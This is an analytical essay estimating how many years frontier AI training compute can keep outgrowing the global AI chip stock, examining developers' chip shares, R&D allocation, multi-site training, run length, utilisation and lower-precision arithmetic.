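The largest run's share of the stock's yearly compute could plausibly rise about fifteenfold from the 0.4% that Grok 4 used. This would keep training compute on its old trend for four to six years, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year. More than half of that time depends on training one model in several data centres at once, which frontier developers rarely do today.

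The share is the product of four fractions:

largest run's share = developer's part of the stock × part of its compute for R&D × part of R&D compute for final runs × largest run's part of final-run compute.

Because the fractions multiply, doubling any of them delays the slowdown equally, by one year at a growth gap of 2.0 or about a year and a half at 1.6. The trade-offs of doubling each one are very different.

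### Getting more of the world's chips

OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used about 7%. In Josh You's illustration for Epoch AI, two companies quadruple their compute every year while the total stock triples. Their combined share rises from 20% to 40% after about two and a half years and to 80% after about five.

The stock has since grown more slowly than in the illustration, increasing 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the two companies still quadrupled their compute each year, they would reach 40% of the stock in 1.6 years and 80% in 3.2.

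The newest growth rates measure spending, which is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's has risen from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. The extra compute this buys depends on prices. The two companies would go from 18% of the stock at the end of 2025 to 40% in about a year and a half if a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, or in nearly three years if prices stayed the same.

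Recently, a dollar may well have bought no more compute than before. You thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total compute spending, according to its amended share prospectus, which Rijo (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company says there that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, although $2 billion of charges for a donation programme also contributed.

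A deal between Anthropic and xAI shows how much a developer will pay for existing chips. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the full $15 billion went to Colossus 1, an H100e would cost about $5.70 an hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for MiniMax and Z.ai. The true figure is lower by an unknown amount because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

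You points out that long contracts tie up much of the existing stock. This matters less while the stock is growing quickly, because a developer can compete for new chips instead. Suppose a developer has 11 of 100 chips and wants 20% of the stock a year later, when there will be 260 chips. It will need 52, so it must get 41 of the 160 new ones, or about a quarter. A developer can probably manage that with money alone, but going from 20% to 40% in the following year would take more than half of all new chips.

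Long contracts also let a developer secure new chips in advance. By early November, Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion a year, not far above what it spends now, though the real schedule is probably uneven. About $121 billion of the total is for cloud services from Google, which is also a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is planning its own data centres too. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains the danger that Anthropic must pay for the contracted capacity even if its customers leave.

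Rivals limit how large one developer's share can get. The five leading developers' combined share of the operating stock rose from 28% to 38% during 2025. If all five kept expanding their compute at that year's pace while the total stock grew about 2.6-fold a year, they would need 98% of it by the end of 2027. That would leave almost nothing for recommendation systems, smaller developers and everyone else, so some of the five will have to slow down. xAI has already rented out much of its capacity.

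About 30% of the world's AI compute seems a reasonable ceiling for one developer. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the world's AI chips and gives half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business. Two companies could each reach 40% only if DeepMind and Meta fell far behind.

### Experiments

A developer can enlarge its biggest run without new chips by reassigning some from experiments. Up to a point, this is the easiest way to raise the run's share, since final runs get only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending. Going from 10% to 20% of R&D compute doubles the final run and cuts the compute for everything else by only 11%. The next doubling, to 40%, cuts the rest by a quarter, and another, to 80%, cuts it by two-thirds.

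Developers hold back because the value of a final run depends on the experiments that precede it. Researchers must choose the model's design, training data and reinforcement-learning tasks before the run begins, and methods that work in a small model can fail in a large one. A mistake also costs ten times as much in a run that is ten times larger. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 is a good reason to test more before scaling up.

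Developers can avoid some experiments by copying others, but apparently not most of them. MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, according to Anthropic, yet it still spent much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI says large developers also copy, by reading the academic literature and hiring researchers from smaller developers. A leader could therefore avoid some experiments too, but there is little sign that it could do without them.

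The length of a run sets a firmer limit on its share. If the fleet stays the same size, a four-month run that uses 30% of a year's R&D compute occupies 90% of the R&D chips for its duration. At 33%, it needs all of them, and experiments stop until it ends. A developer whose fleet is growing quickly can give a run a slightly larger share by scheduling it late in the year.

### Customers

Serving customers uses about half of OpenAI's compute and a smaller part of Anthropic's. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Its revenue over the same period was $16.3 billion, or more than $5 per dollar of inference compute. This ratio is somewhat overstated because Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms at their full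 price.

At such a ratio, a developer must take a lot of compute from customers to enlarge a run. Raising R&D from 50% to 70% of the developer's compute can keep the largest run on trend for another six to nine months, but it leaves customers with 40% less compute than they would otherwise have had. Revenue from customers also pays for later chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better AI.

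This loop was still growing faster than the stock in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Growth had started to slow, with Anthropic's quarterly revenue up 47% in the third quarter after rising 144% in the second. But 47% a quarter still compounds to more than 4.6-fold a year.

Demand from customers could also rise faster than chips can serve it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It modelled the time chips spend calculating and moving data through memory, then adjusted the result to match 111 real tests. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests. For requests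 of 128,000 tokens, which are common when AI agents work on large software projects, the figure fell to 500 million.

Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second by extending the heavy use reported at Meta and Apple to every software engineer who uses AI daily. The number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together had been growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to serve a fixed model grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, even demand at the top of the estimated range would take about 18 months to use up the capacity for short requests. For very long requests, demand may already have exceeded capacity.

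These estimates are extremely rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing the tokens are, and falling prices have encouraged some of the growth. Newer chips are also much better at inference. Epoch AI puts growth over the year to November 2026 at 4.6-fold for the capacity to serve AI agents and 2.6-fold for computing power, so each H100e could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

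That gain reduces the pressure on training but doesn't remove it. If demand grew tenfold and capacity 4.6-fold, the share of the world's chips used for inference would still have to more than double each year. That share starts at a third or a half, so it can't keep doubling for long. Prices would rise instead, and many users would move to smaller models, which are improving quickly.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that a developer will protect R&D even when customers want more compute. In the first half of 2026, it cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use Claude at other times, yet spent most of its compute budget on R&D. It also schedules training around peak hours to lower its costs, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Training at night uses chips that would otherwise sit idle, though this probably suits experiments better than a months-long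 run that needs all its chips at once.

If Anthropic already gives about two-thirds of its compute to R&D, it has little left to gain here. OpenAI has more room, having given R&D roughly three-quarters of its compute in 2024. A ceiling of 70% seems about right for a company that has to earn its own money.

### Training in more than one data centre

A developer may have enough chips for a larger run but not have them in one place. Since late 2024, the largest data centre has held 2–3.5% of all AI chips sold, or about 3–4% of those in operation. A four-month run that filled it would use a little over 1% of the operating stock's yearly compute. Starting from 0.4%, the largest run's share could grow only about threefold before the run outgrew the site.

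Developers could build larger sites, but these need very large power connections. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and their power needs doubled each year. Training compute grew considerably faster than the computing power of these supercomputers.

Anthropic's recent deals show why capacity is split across sites. One group of projects for the company has five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each, for a total of 1,428 megawatts. Different developers already controlled the land, permits and power connections, so Epoch AI argues that Anthropic can expand faster by working with several of them than by waiting for one company to build everything. If all five sites used the same type of chip, a training run that linked them could use 3.3 times as many chips as a run at the largest site.

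In the simplest arrangement, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites average the changes they have calculated so the copies stay identical. For a trillion-parameter model, the changes amount to about 2 terabytes if each takes 16 bits. A 10-terabit-per-second connection can send them in 1.6 seconds, while a 1-terabit-per-second connection takes 16 seconds. If the calculations for a step take 20 seconds, waiting for the data adds 8% to the time with the faster connection and 80% with the slower one.

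Engineers can reduce the wait by sending some of the data while the chips are still calculating. They can also average less often, though this may make training less effective. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds. The main requirement is a lot of fibre between the sites.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites. Much of it is running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which each site can do on its own. The sites only need to send back the attempts and receive an updated model from time to time. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, the size of the biggest site should matter less.

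Linking sites lets one run use more of the chips its developer already has. It doesn't add chips to the stock, so the gain ends when the run is using all the chips the developer can spare. Companies have shown that the method works at a smaller scale, so engineering difficulties are unlikely to keep frontier runs at one site for many years.

### A ceiling for every fraction

The table combines these limits, starting from OpenAI's 2025 figures. The ceilings are judgments based on the evidence above. The table assumes that the largest run always takes three-quarters of the compute for final runs, because a developer still has to train smaller models for cheaper uses. The growth gaps of 1.6 and 2.0 correspond to training compute growing fourfold and fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.5-fold.

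| Fraction | 2025 | Ceiling | Possible rise | Years gained, gap 1.6 | Years gained, gap 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's part of the operating stock | 11% | 30% | 2.7-fold | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Part of its compute for R&D | 50% | 70% | 1.4-fold | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Part of R&D compute for final runs | 10% | 40% | 4-fold | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Largest run's part of final-run compute | 75% | 75% | none | 0 | 0 |
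| **Largest run's share of yearly compute** | **0.4%** | **6.3%** | **15-fold** | **5.8** | **3.9** |

At the ceiling, the run uses 30% of the developer's R&D compute for the year. If it lasts four months, it occupies about 19% of the world's operating chips during that time. That would require linking roughly four to seven data centres, each as large as the world's largest. If runs had to stay at one site, the time gained would fall from 5.8 to 2.3 years at the smaller gap, and from 3.9 to 1.6 years at the larger.

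At $2 per chip-hour, a run using 6.3% of the December 2026 operating stock's annual capacity would cost about $46 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. The same share would cost more as the stock grew, unless compute became cheaper just as fast.

Lower ceilings shorten the delay considerably. If one developer could get only 20% of the stock, give 60% of that to R&D and use 25% of its R&D compute for final runs, the largest run's share would stop rising at about 2.3%. That would delay the slowdown by 3.6 years at a gap of 1.6 and by 2.4 years at a gap of 2.0.

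The starting share matters just as much, and nobody outside the companies knows it for December 2026. If a secret run already uses 0.9% of the stock's yearly compute, developers could keep raising the share for 4.1 years at the smaller gap, or 2.8 years at the larger, before reaching the 6.3% ceiling. If no run has exceeded Grok 4, the share has fallen to about 0.1%, and they could keep raising it for six to nine years.

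The calculation also treats the four fractions as independent, which they aren't. A developer that diverts compute from serving customers will find it harder to pay for 30% of the world's chips. One that cuts its experiments may train a larger but worse model and lose customers to a rival. These tradeoffs make it harder to reach all the ceilings together, so 6.3% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

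### Pooling most of the world's chips

A government or a merger could avoid some of these limits by putting several developers' chips into one project. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100e, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. This was 38% of the operating stock, not far above the 30% that the scenario allows a single company. Pooling it would therefore delay the slowdown by about half a year or less compared with a run at that 30% ceiling.

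The merged project might gain more by dropping duplicate experiments. Suppose five developers each have 100 units of R&D compute and use 90 for experiments and 10 for a final run. Together they use 450 units for experiments and 50 for final runs. If the merged project needed only 150 units for experiments, it would have 350 for a final run, 35 times what each developer used before. Pooling could clearly free a lot of compute, but this example overstates the gain, since separate teams don't run identical experiments and rivalry may help them find better methods.

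In the most extreme case, a state project takes 80% of the world's operating chips for four months and uses them all for one run. The run gets 27% of that year's compute, about four times the scenario's ceiling. This delays the slowdown by another 3.1 years at a gap of 1.6 and 2.1 years at a gap of 2.0.

Such a project could use up the remaining room in a single step. If about 42 million H100e are operating at the end of 2026, 80% of them could perform roughly 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in four months, about 240 times the compute used to train Grok 4. On the trend of fivefold growth per year, no run would reach that size until about the end of 2028. Davidson worried about this kind of sudden jump.

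After the jump, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a project that kept 80% of the chips could grow its training runs only 2.5-fold a year. A company whose share had stopped at 6.3% could grow its runs at the same rate, but from a lower level.

Building the pool would also be much harder than the arithmetic implies. The chips are spread over many sites in different countries, and Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different software. A purely national project would leave out whatever its rivals own, and a Chinese one would probably start with far fewer chips than an American one. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

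Taking chips from customers could also slow the stock's later growth. Anthropic alone had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and lenders finance new data centres because they expect revenue like this to continue. A state that switched off AI services for months would have to replace the lost money just to keep the stock growing 2.5-fold a year.

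## Longer runs, higher utilisation and lower precision

A developer can also get more training compute from the chips it already has by running them for longer, keeping them busier or using less precise arithmetic. Training compute has outgrown the stock mostly because runs have become longer, and if the measured trend continues, run length will reach its economic limit in 2027. Higher utilisation and lower precision might together multiply training compute by about four, but only once.

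### How much longer runs have contributed

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models that ranked among the five largest when they came out. Their training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so the computing power in use during a run has grown about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), barely faster than the 3.3-fold growth of the total compute stock. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for four-fifths of the gap between growth in training compute and growth in the stock.

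Other estimates of the growth in computing power are slightly lower. The 3.4-fold figure from Pilz and colleagues isn't a fully independent check, because they filled in some missing run lengths from a trend. Epoch AI's draft analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, gives 3.2-fold for 19 models with known durations, but its text also gives 2.4-fold without explaining the difference. The higher figure better fits the 4.8-fold growth in training compute that the draft reports, since 3.2 × 1.4 is about 4.5.

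If runs stop getting longer and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of the chips must double every year to keep training compute growing fivefold a year. If runs keep getting longer, that share would have to grow only 1.4-fold a year.

Frontier training runs may already have stopped getting longer. The trend implies runs of about seven and a half months in December 2026, but outside estimates for the largest runs are three to four months. GPT-4's run took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). If the outside estimates are right, frontier runs have hardly lengthened since GPT-4, and developers could still roughly double their length.

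Longer runs would make it easier to reach the 6.3% ceiling on the largest run's share of yearly compute, but wouldn't raise it. If a run at that ceiling lasted 8.6 months instead of four, it would need 9% of the world's operating chips instead of 19%, and 42% of its developer's R&D chips instead of 90%. It would fit in two or three of the largest data centres instead of four to seven, and its developer could keep running experiments at the same time.

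### The longest run worth making

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out when extra training time stops being worthwhile. It assumes a developer who has a fixed budget and must finish by a fixed date. Starting later gives the run better chips and algorithms but less time.

Let the run last *L* years and end at time *T*, so it starts at *T* − *L*. Computing power per dollar improves at a logarithmic rate *h*, which is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. Algorithms improve at a logarithmic rate *a*, so each operation achieves more. The developer fixes both the chips and the algorithms at the start. The useful compute from each dollar is then proportional to

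e^((*h* + *a*)(*T* − *L*)) × *L*.

The first part falls as the run gets longer, because an earlier start means worse chips and algorithms. The second part rises. Setting the derivative with respect to *L* to zero gives

1 − (*h* + *a*) × *L* = 0, so *L* = 1 ÷ (*h* + *a*).

Adding a day to a 100-day run gives it 1% more time. That is worth doing only if chips and algorithms together improve by less than 1% a day.

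Epoch AI's newer calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs keep lengthening on the 1.4-fold trend, they will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

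Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the optimal run length. Sevilla and colleagues originally used a 44-fold gain over seven years in computer vision, about 1.7-fold a year, which gave an optimum of 14.6 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models: compute needs that halve every eight months, a threefold yearly gain and a fourfold yearly gain. These give optimal lengths of 9.0, 8.6 and 7.1 months respectively. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the optimum would be 12 months, and if they stopped improving, it would be more than three years.

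### Changing a run after it starts

The 8.6-month figure also assumes a fixed budget. When budgets are growing, a developer that waits can afford more chips, which favours shorter runs. Epoch AI leaves out this effect because it believes developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Reflection has done something close to this with its openly available model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes resizing the group of chips updating the model across five configurations during reinforcement learning, without losing the training state.

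But adding chips during a run doesn't fully cancel the effect of growing budgets if the developer fixes the training method at the start, a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. Chips that join later then have to use an outdated method. The faster the budget grows, the more of the run's compute arrives late, so starting later still has an advantage.

The table applies their formulas to the old and new inputs. The new column assumes training budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, a rate Pilz and colleagues cite for training costs.

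| Case | Best length, 2022 inputs | Best length, newer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, only chips improve | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Fixed budget, chips and algorithms improve | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Growing budget, no changes after the start | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Growing budget, chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |

The last row seems closest to a frontier developer's situation. The trend would have reached 6.9 months around September 2026, eight months before Epoch AI's central date.

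If developers can also change the training method mid-run, much longer runs make sense. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with a better learning method. If they could adopt every improvement this way, only better chips would give them a reason to delay starting a run, and the optimal run length would return to 3.3 years. But some improvements, such as a different model design, usually require a fresh start.

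A developer can also build successive models on one base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from further training of that base. This avoids much of the drawback of a long run, because the company can release models along the way. Epoch AI counts a base model's compute towards each model built on it, so such a series could exceed nine months of training in its data.

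If the developer's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year and the series always gets the same fraction of it, 18 months of training produce only about 1.6 times as much compute as 8.6 months ending on the same date. The earlier months add less because the fleet was much smaller then.

### How developers choose the length

The formula poorly describes how developers plan. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs and found that the average run used chips that were about two and a half years out of date and had roughly half the price-performance of the best available. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months seldom changes which chips it can use. The formula also charges the full cost of the chips to a single model, even though they keep their value after the run.

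The longest run in that dataset lasted six months, which exceeded only the shortest of the limits being tested. In a reply, a member of Epoch AI accepted that developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected an upper limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving quickly.

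Competition probably limits training runs to a shorter length than the formula does. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI was under strong market pressure and didn't have time for another large pre-training run followed by extensive post-training. A developer in that position may stop well before nine months, even if a longer run would give it more compute per dollar.

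### Utilisation

Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database. Raising utilisation from 35% to 50% would multiply training compute by 1.4. That would extend the old trend by nine months at a growth gap of 1.6, or six months at 2.0.

Some new models were trained at utilisation well below this range. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days and reached 21% utilisation when running steadily. Slow warm-ups after restarts lowered the average to 18%. The run restarted 103 times and typically lost about an hour each time. Only 77% of the time went to training steps that Reflection kept, partly because it used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Based on the model's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens, I estimate that the run took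 about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of what the chips could have done at peak.

Engineers can recover some of this. Reflection's fixes raised the fraction of time spent on useful steps from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run. But further fixes could add at most 8 percentage points.

Very large runs also face a physical limit. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models what happens as developers split training across more chips. Each chip does less arithmetic per unit of data it exchanges. Developers can compensate by processing more text at each step, but only up to a point, and the layers of a model must still run in order. In a three-month run using 2024 technology, utilisation starts to fall significantly above about 10^28 FLOP. Above about 10^31 FLOP, delays in sending data make the run impossible.

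On the old trend, the largest run would pass 10^28 FLOP in 2027. Faster links between chips could raise the first limit to about 10^30 FLOP, so a sudden drop in utilisation in 2027 is unlikely. Longer runs should also help, because they need fewer chips for the same compute. Still, high utilisation is harder to achieve in larger runs, so the 1.1-fold yearly rise that Epoch AI found among 22 models may not continue.

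Reinforcement learning lowers average utilisation further. The model must generate many responses before it can learn from them, and it produces each response one token at a time. For every token, the chips must load all the model's weights from memory, so they spend much of their time waiting for data, as *TIDE* (2026) explains. A few responses also take far longer than the rest. In one test, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that chips lost about half their time waiting for the slowest worker.

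During reinforcement learning, developers can train the model on finished responses while other chips generate new ones. This reduces idle time, but *TAILROLL* (2026) notes that some chips still sit idle while the system collects a batch. Reflection trained Beam this way, with about four to five chips generating responses for every chip that updated the model. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 chips for four weeks and used more than twice as much chip time as pre-training.

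As reinforcement learning grows, a FLOP count will understate how many chips a run uses. A run that divides its chip time equally between pre-training at 35% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10% averages 22.5%, so it performs about a third fewer operations than a run that spends the same chip time entirely on pre-training.

### Lower precision

Shorter number formats raise a chip's speed, but new ones have spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format for 272 notable models and found that two 16-bit formats each took about three years to be used in half of new models. If 8-bit training follows that pattern, it would become standard around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit.

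Nvidia has moved to lower precision faster. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), it trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, and the loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points during that run, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in 16-bit arithmetic for 74 billion tokens. The loss of the copies differed from that of the main run by less than 0.4% on average.

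This is good evidence that 4-bit training works, though it relies on a short switch to 16-bit instead of a full 16-bit run. Training the model also took only about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than 1% of Grok 4's training compute. Other developers are more cautious. Reflection, for example, trained Beam mainly in 16-bit arithmetic.

The gain is smaller than the number of bits suggests because some calculations still need higher precision. Nvidia kept the last 15% of Nemotron's layers and several other parts out of 4-bit. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) likewise found that models need some high-precision layers to recover their accuracy at scale. Suppose 15% of the operations stay in 16-bit and the rest run four times as fast. The whole computation then runs

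1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8 times as fast.

That would keep training compute on its old trend for about two years at a growth gap of 1.6, or a year and a half at 2.0. A developer that already uses 8-bit arithmetic for those operations would gain only 1.6-fold, enough for about a year at a gap of 1.6 or eight months at 2.0. The real gain would be smaller, since lower precision doesn't shorten every wait for data. There is also little room to reduce precision below 4-bit.

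### When a format changes only the measure

Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and uses the extra speed to process twice as many tokens, the FLOP count doubles. The higher count reflects more training, provided the loss of precision does little harm. If the developer instead processes the same tokens in half the time, the count stays the same.

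A run's estimated compute can also change without any change in the training. Someone who estimates it from the run's chips and duration, and wrongly assumes 8-bit arithmetic for a 16-bit run, will get twice the true figure at the same assumed utilisation.

Utilisation figures have the same problem. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations a second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 19% of its 8-bit peak. Training software from the Kempner Institute, a research centre at Harvard, uses the 16-bit peak by default, so anyone training in 8-bit has to enter the 8-bit peak by hand. A 4-bit run could exceed 100% utilisation if measured against the 16-bit peak.

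The choice of format can also affect growth rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of the leading company-owned clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, but the rate was 3.0-fold when they rated each cluster at its fastest format. The second rate is higher because newer chips support shorter formats, which don't benefit a developer that keeps training in 16-bit.

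## When training growth is expected to slow

Most forecasts made since 2024 predict that growth in frontier AI compute will slow sometime between 2027 and 2030. They rest on different limits: the money available for one cluster, the time needed to build factories, or the share of the world's chips that leading developers can get. Some predict when growth will slow in a developer's total compute rather than in its largest training run, and the two slowdowns could come years apart.

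### Two early predictions

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* described a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used in the largest AI experiments over six years, or roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for several more years, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in training compute. Computing was getting ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, so if compute for the largest experiments grew tenfold a year, their cost would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. From there, the trend would last 3.5 to 4.5 years if a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, or five to six years if the US government spent 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another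 three or four years.

The tenfold trend ended well before any of those limits, which is consistent with Carey's description of the dates as upper bounds. By Carey's figures, the trend would have reached a 10^27 FLOP training run by early 2022, but Grok 4 used only half that much compute in July 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4 would have cost about $800 million, or 4% of Carey's spending limit for a company.

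Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend and found that the largest run would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move back by only 11 months. They also compared the trend with the supply of chips. By their count, 35 million AI processors a year were going into data centres, where each lasted three years. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed all of them for three years.

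They expected the trend to break within two or three years and correctly suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* later put the doubling time at about six months and concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's trend had overstated the pace by about a factor of two. By the end of 2025, the old trend would have reached about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, some 3,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

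But Lohn and Musser also wrongly expected progress to depend much less on massive increases in compute. The largest known run grew 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which shows that growth can stay very fast even after a trend breaks.

Their chip count was also far too high, but this hardly affected the date they predicted, because on a trend that steep a tenfold error in the supply moves the limit by only one year. Training compute now outgrows the stock by a factor of about 2 per year, so the same error would move the limit by 3.3 years. Forecasters now have to estimate the stock, and the share of it that goes to one training run, much more carefully.

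### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would produce a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint in 2030 | Supply | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
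| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for one run | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays in each training step | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would very likely be possible, and that power would be the first constraint to limit the size of training runs, followed by chips. The study mostly left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

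The median chip estimate was 100 million H100e for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The estimate is for a developer that has 10–40% of the world's AI chips, puts 80% of them into training, and trains for two to nine months. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that developers should give comparable compute to training and serving models. Under that rule, if training compute grows fourfold a year, about 80% of the total goes to training new models.

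OpenAI's 11% of the operating stock fits the first assumption, but the assumption that a developer puts 80% of its chips into one run looks much too high. OpenAI gave half of its compute to R&D in 2025, and final runs probably got about a tenth of that half. The rule of thumb leaves out experiments, which turned out to be the largest part of R&D. A developer could still do what Epoch AI described. If it had 20% of the world's chips and used 80% of them in one run for a little over four months, the run would take about 6% of the stock's yearly compute, close to the 6.3% ceiling worked out earlier for a very determined company.

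The supply of chips has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's stock, that stock would have to be about 100 million. With additions growing 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that size around September 2027. If the 100 million refers to a single year's production instead, production reaches that level in 2028, still earlier than Epoch AI expected.

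So a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP looks easier than it did in 2024. If hyperscaler spending levels off after 2027, as analysts forecast, the stock would reach about 450 million H100e at the end of 2030, and the run would use about 4% of the stock's yearly compute. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the run would use less than 1%. But if nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4, the largest run must now grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030.

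### Power for one run and power for the stock

Epoch AI expected the 2030 run to need about 6 gigawatts. It scaled up 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts. It then divided by 24, because it expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Runs haven't lengthened that much yet. If the 2030 run lasts four months instead of the assumed seven, it would need about 11 gigawatts, more than any campus Epoch AI thought likely by then, so developers would have to link several sites.

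There should be enough power for that. In 2024 Epoch AI thought US data centres could have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), which reports on an International Energy Agency study, gives a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts for 93 large "AI factories" alone. The two figures may cover different regions, but the outlook has improved.

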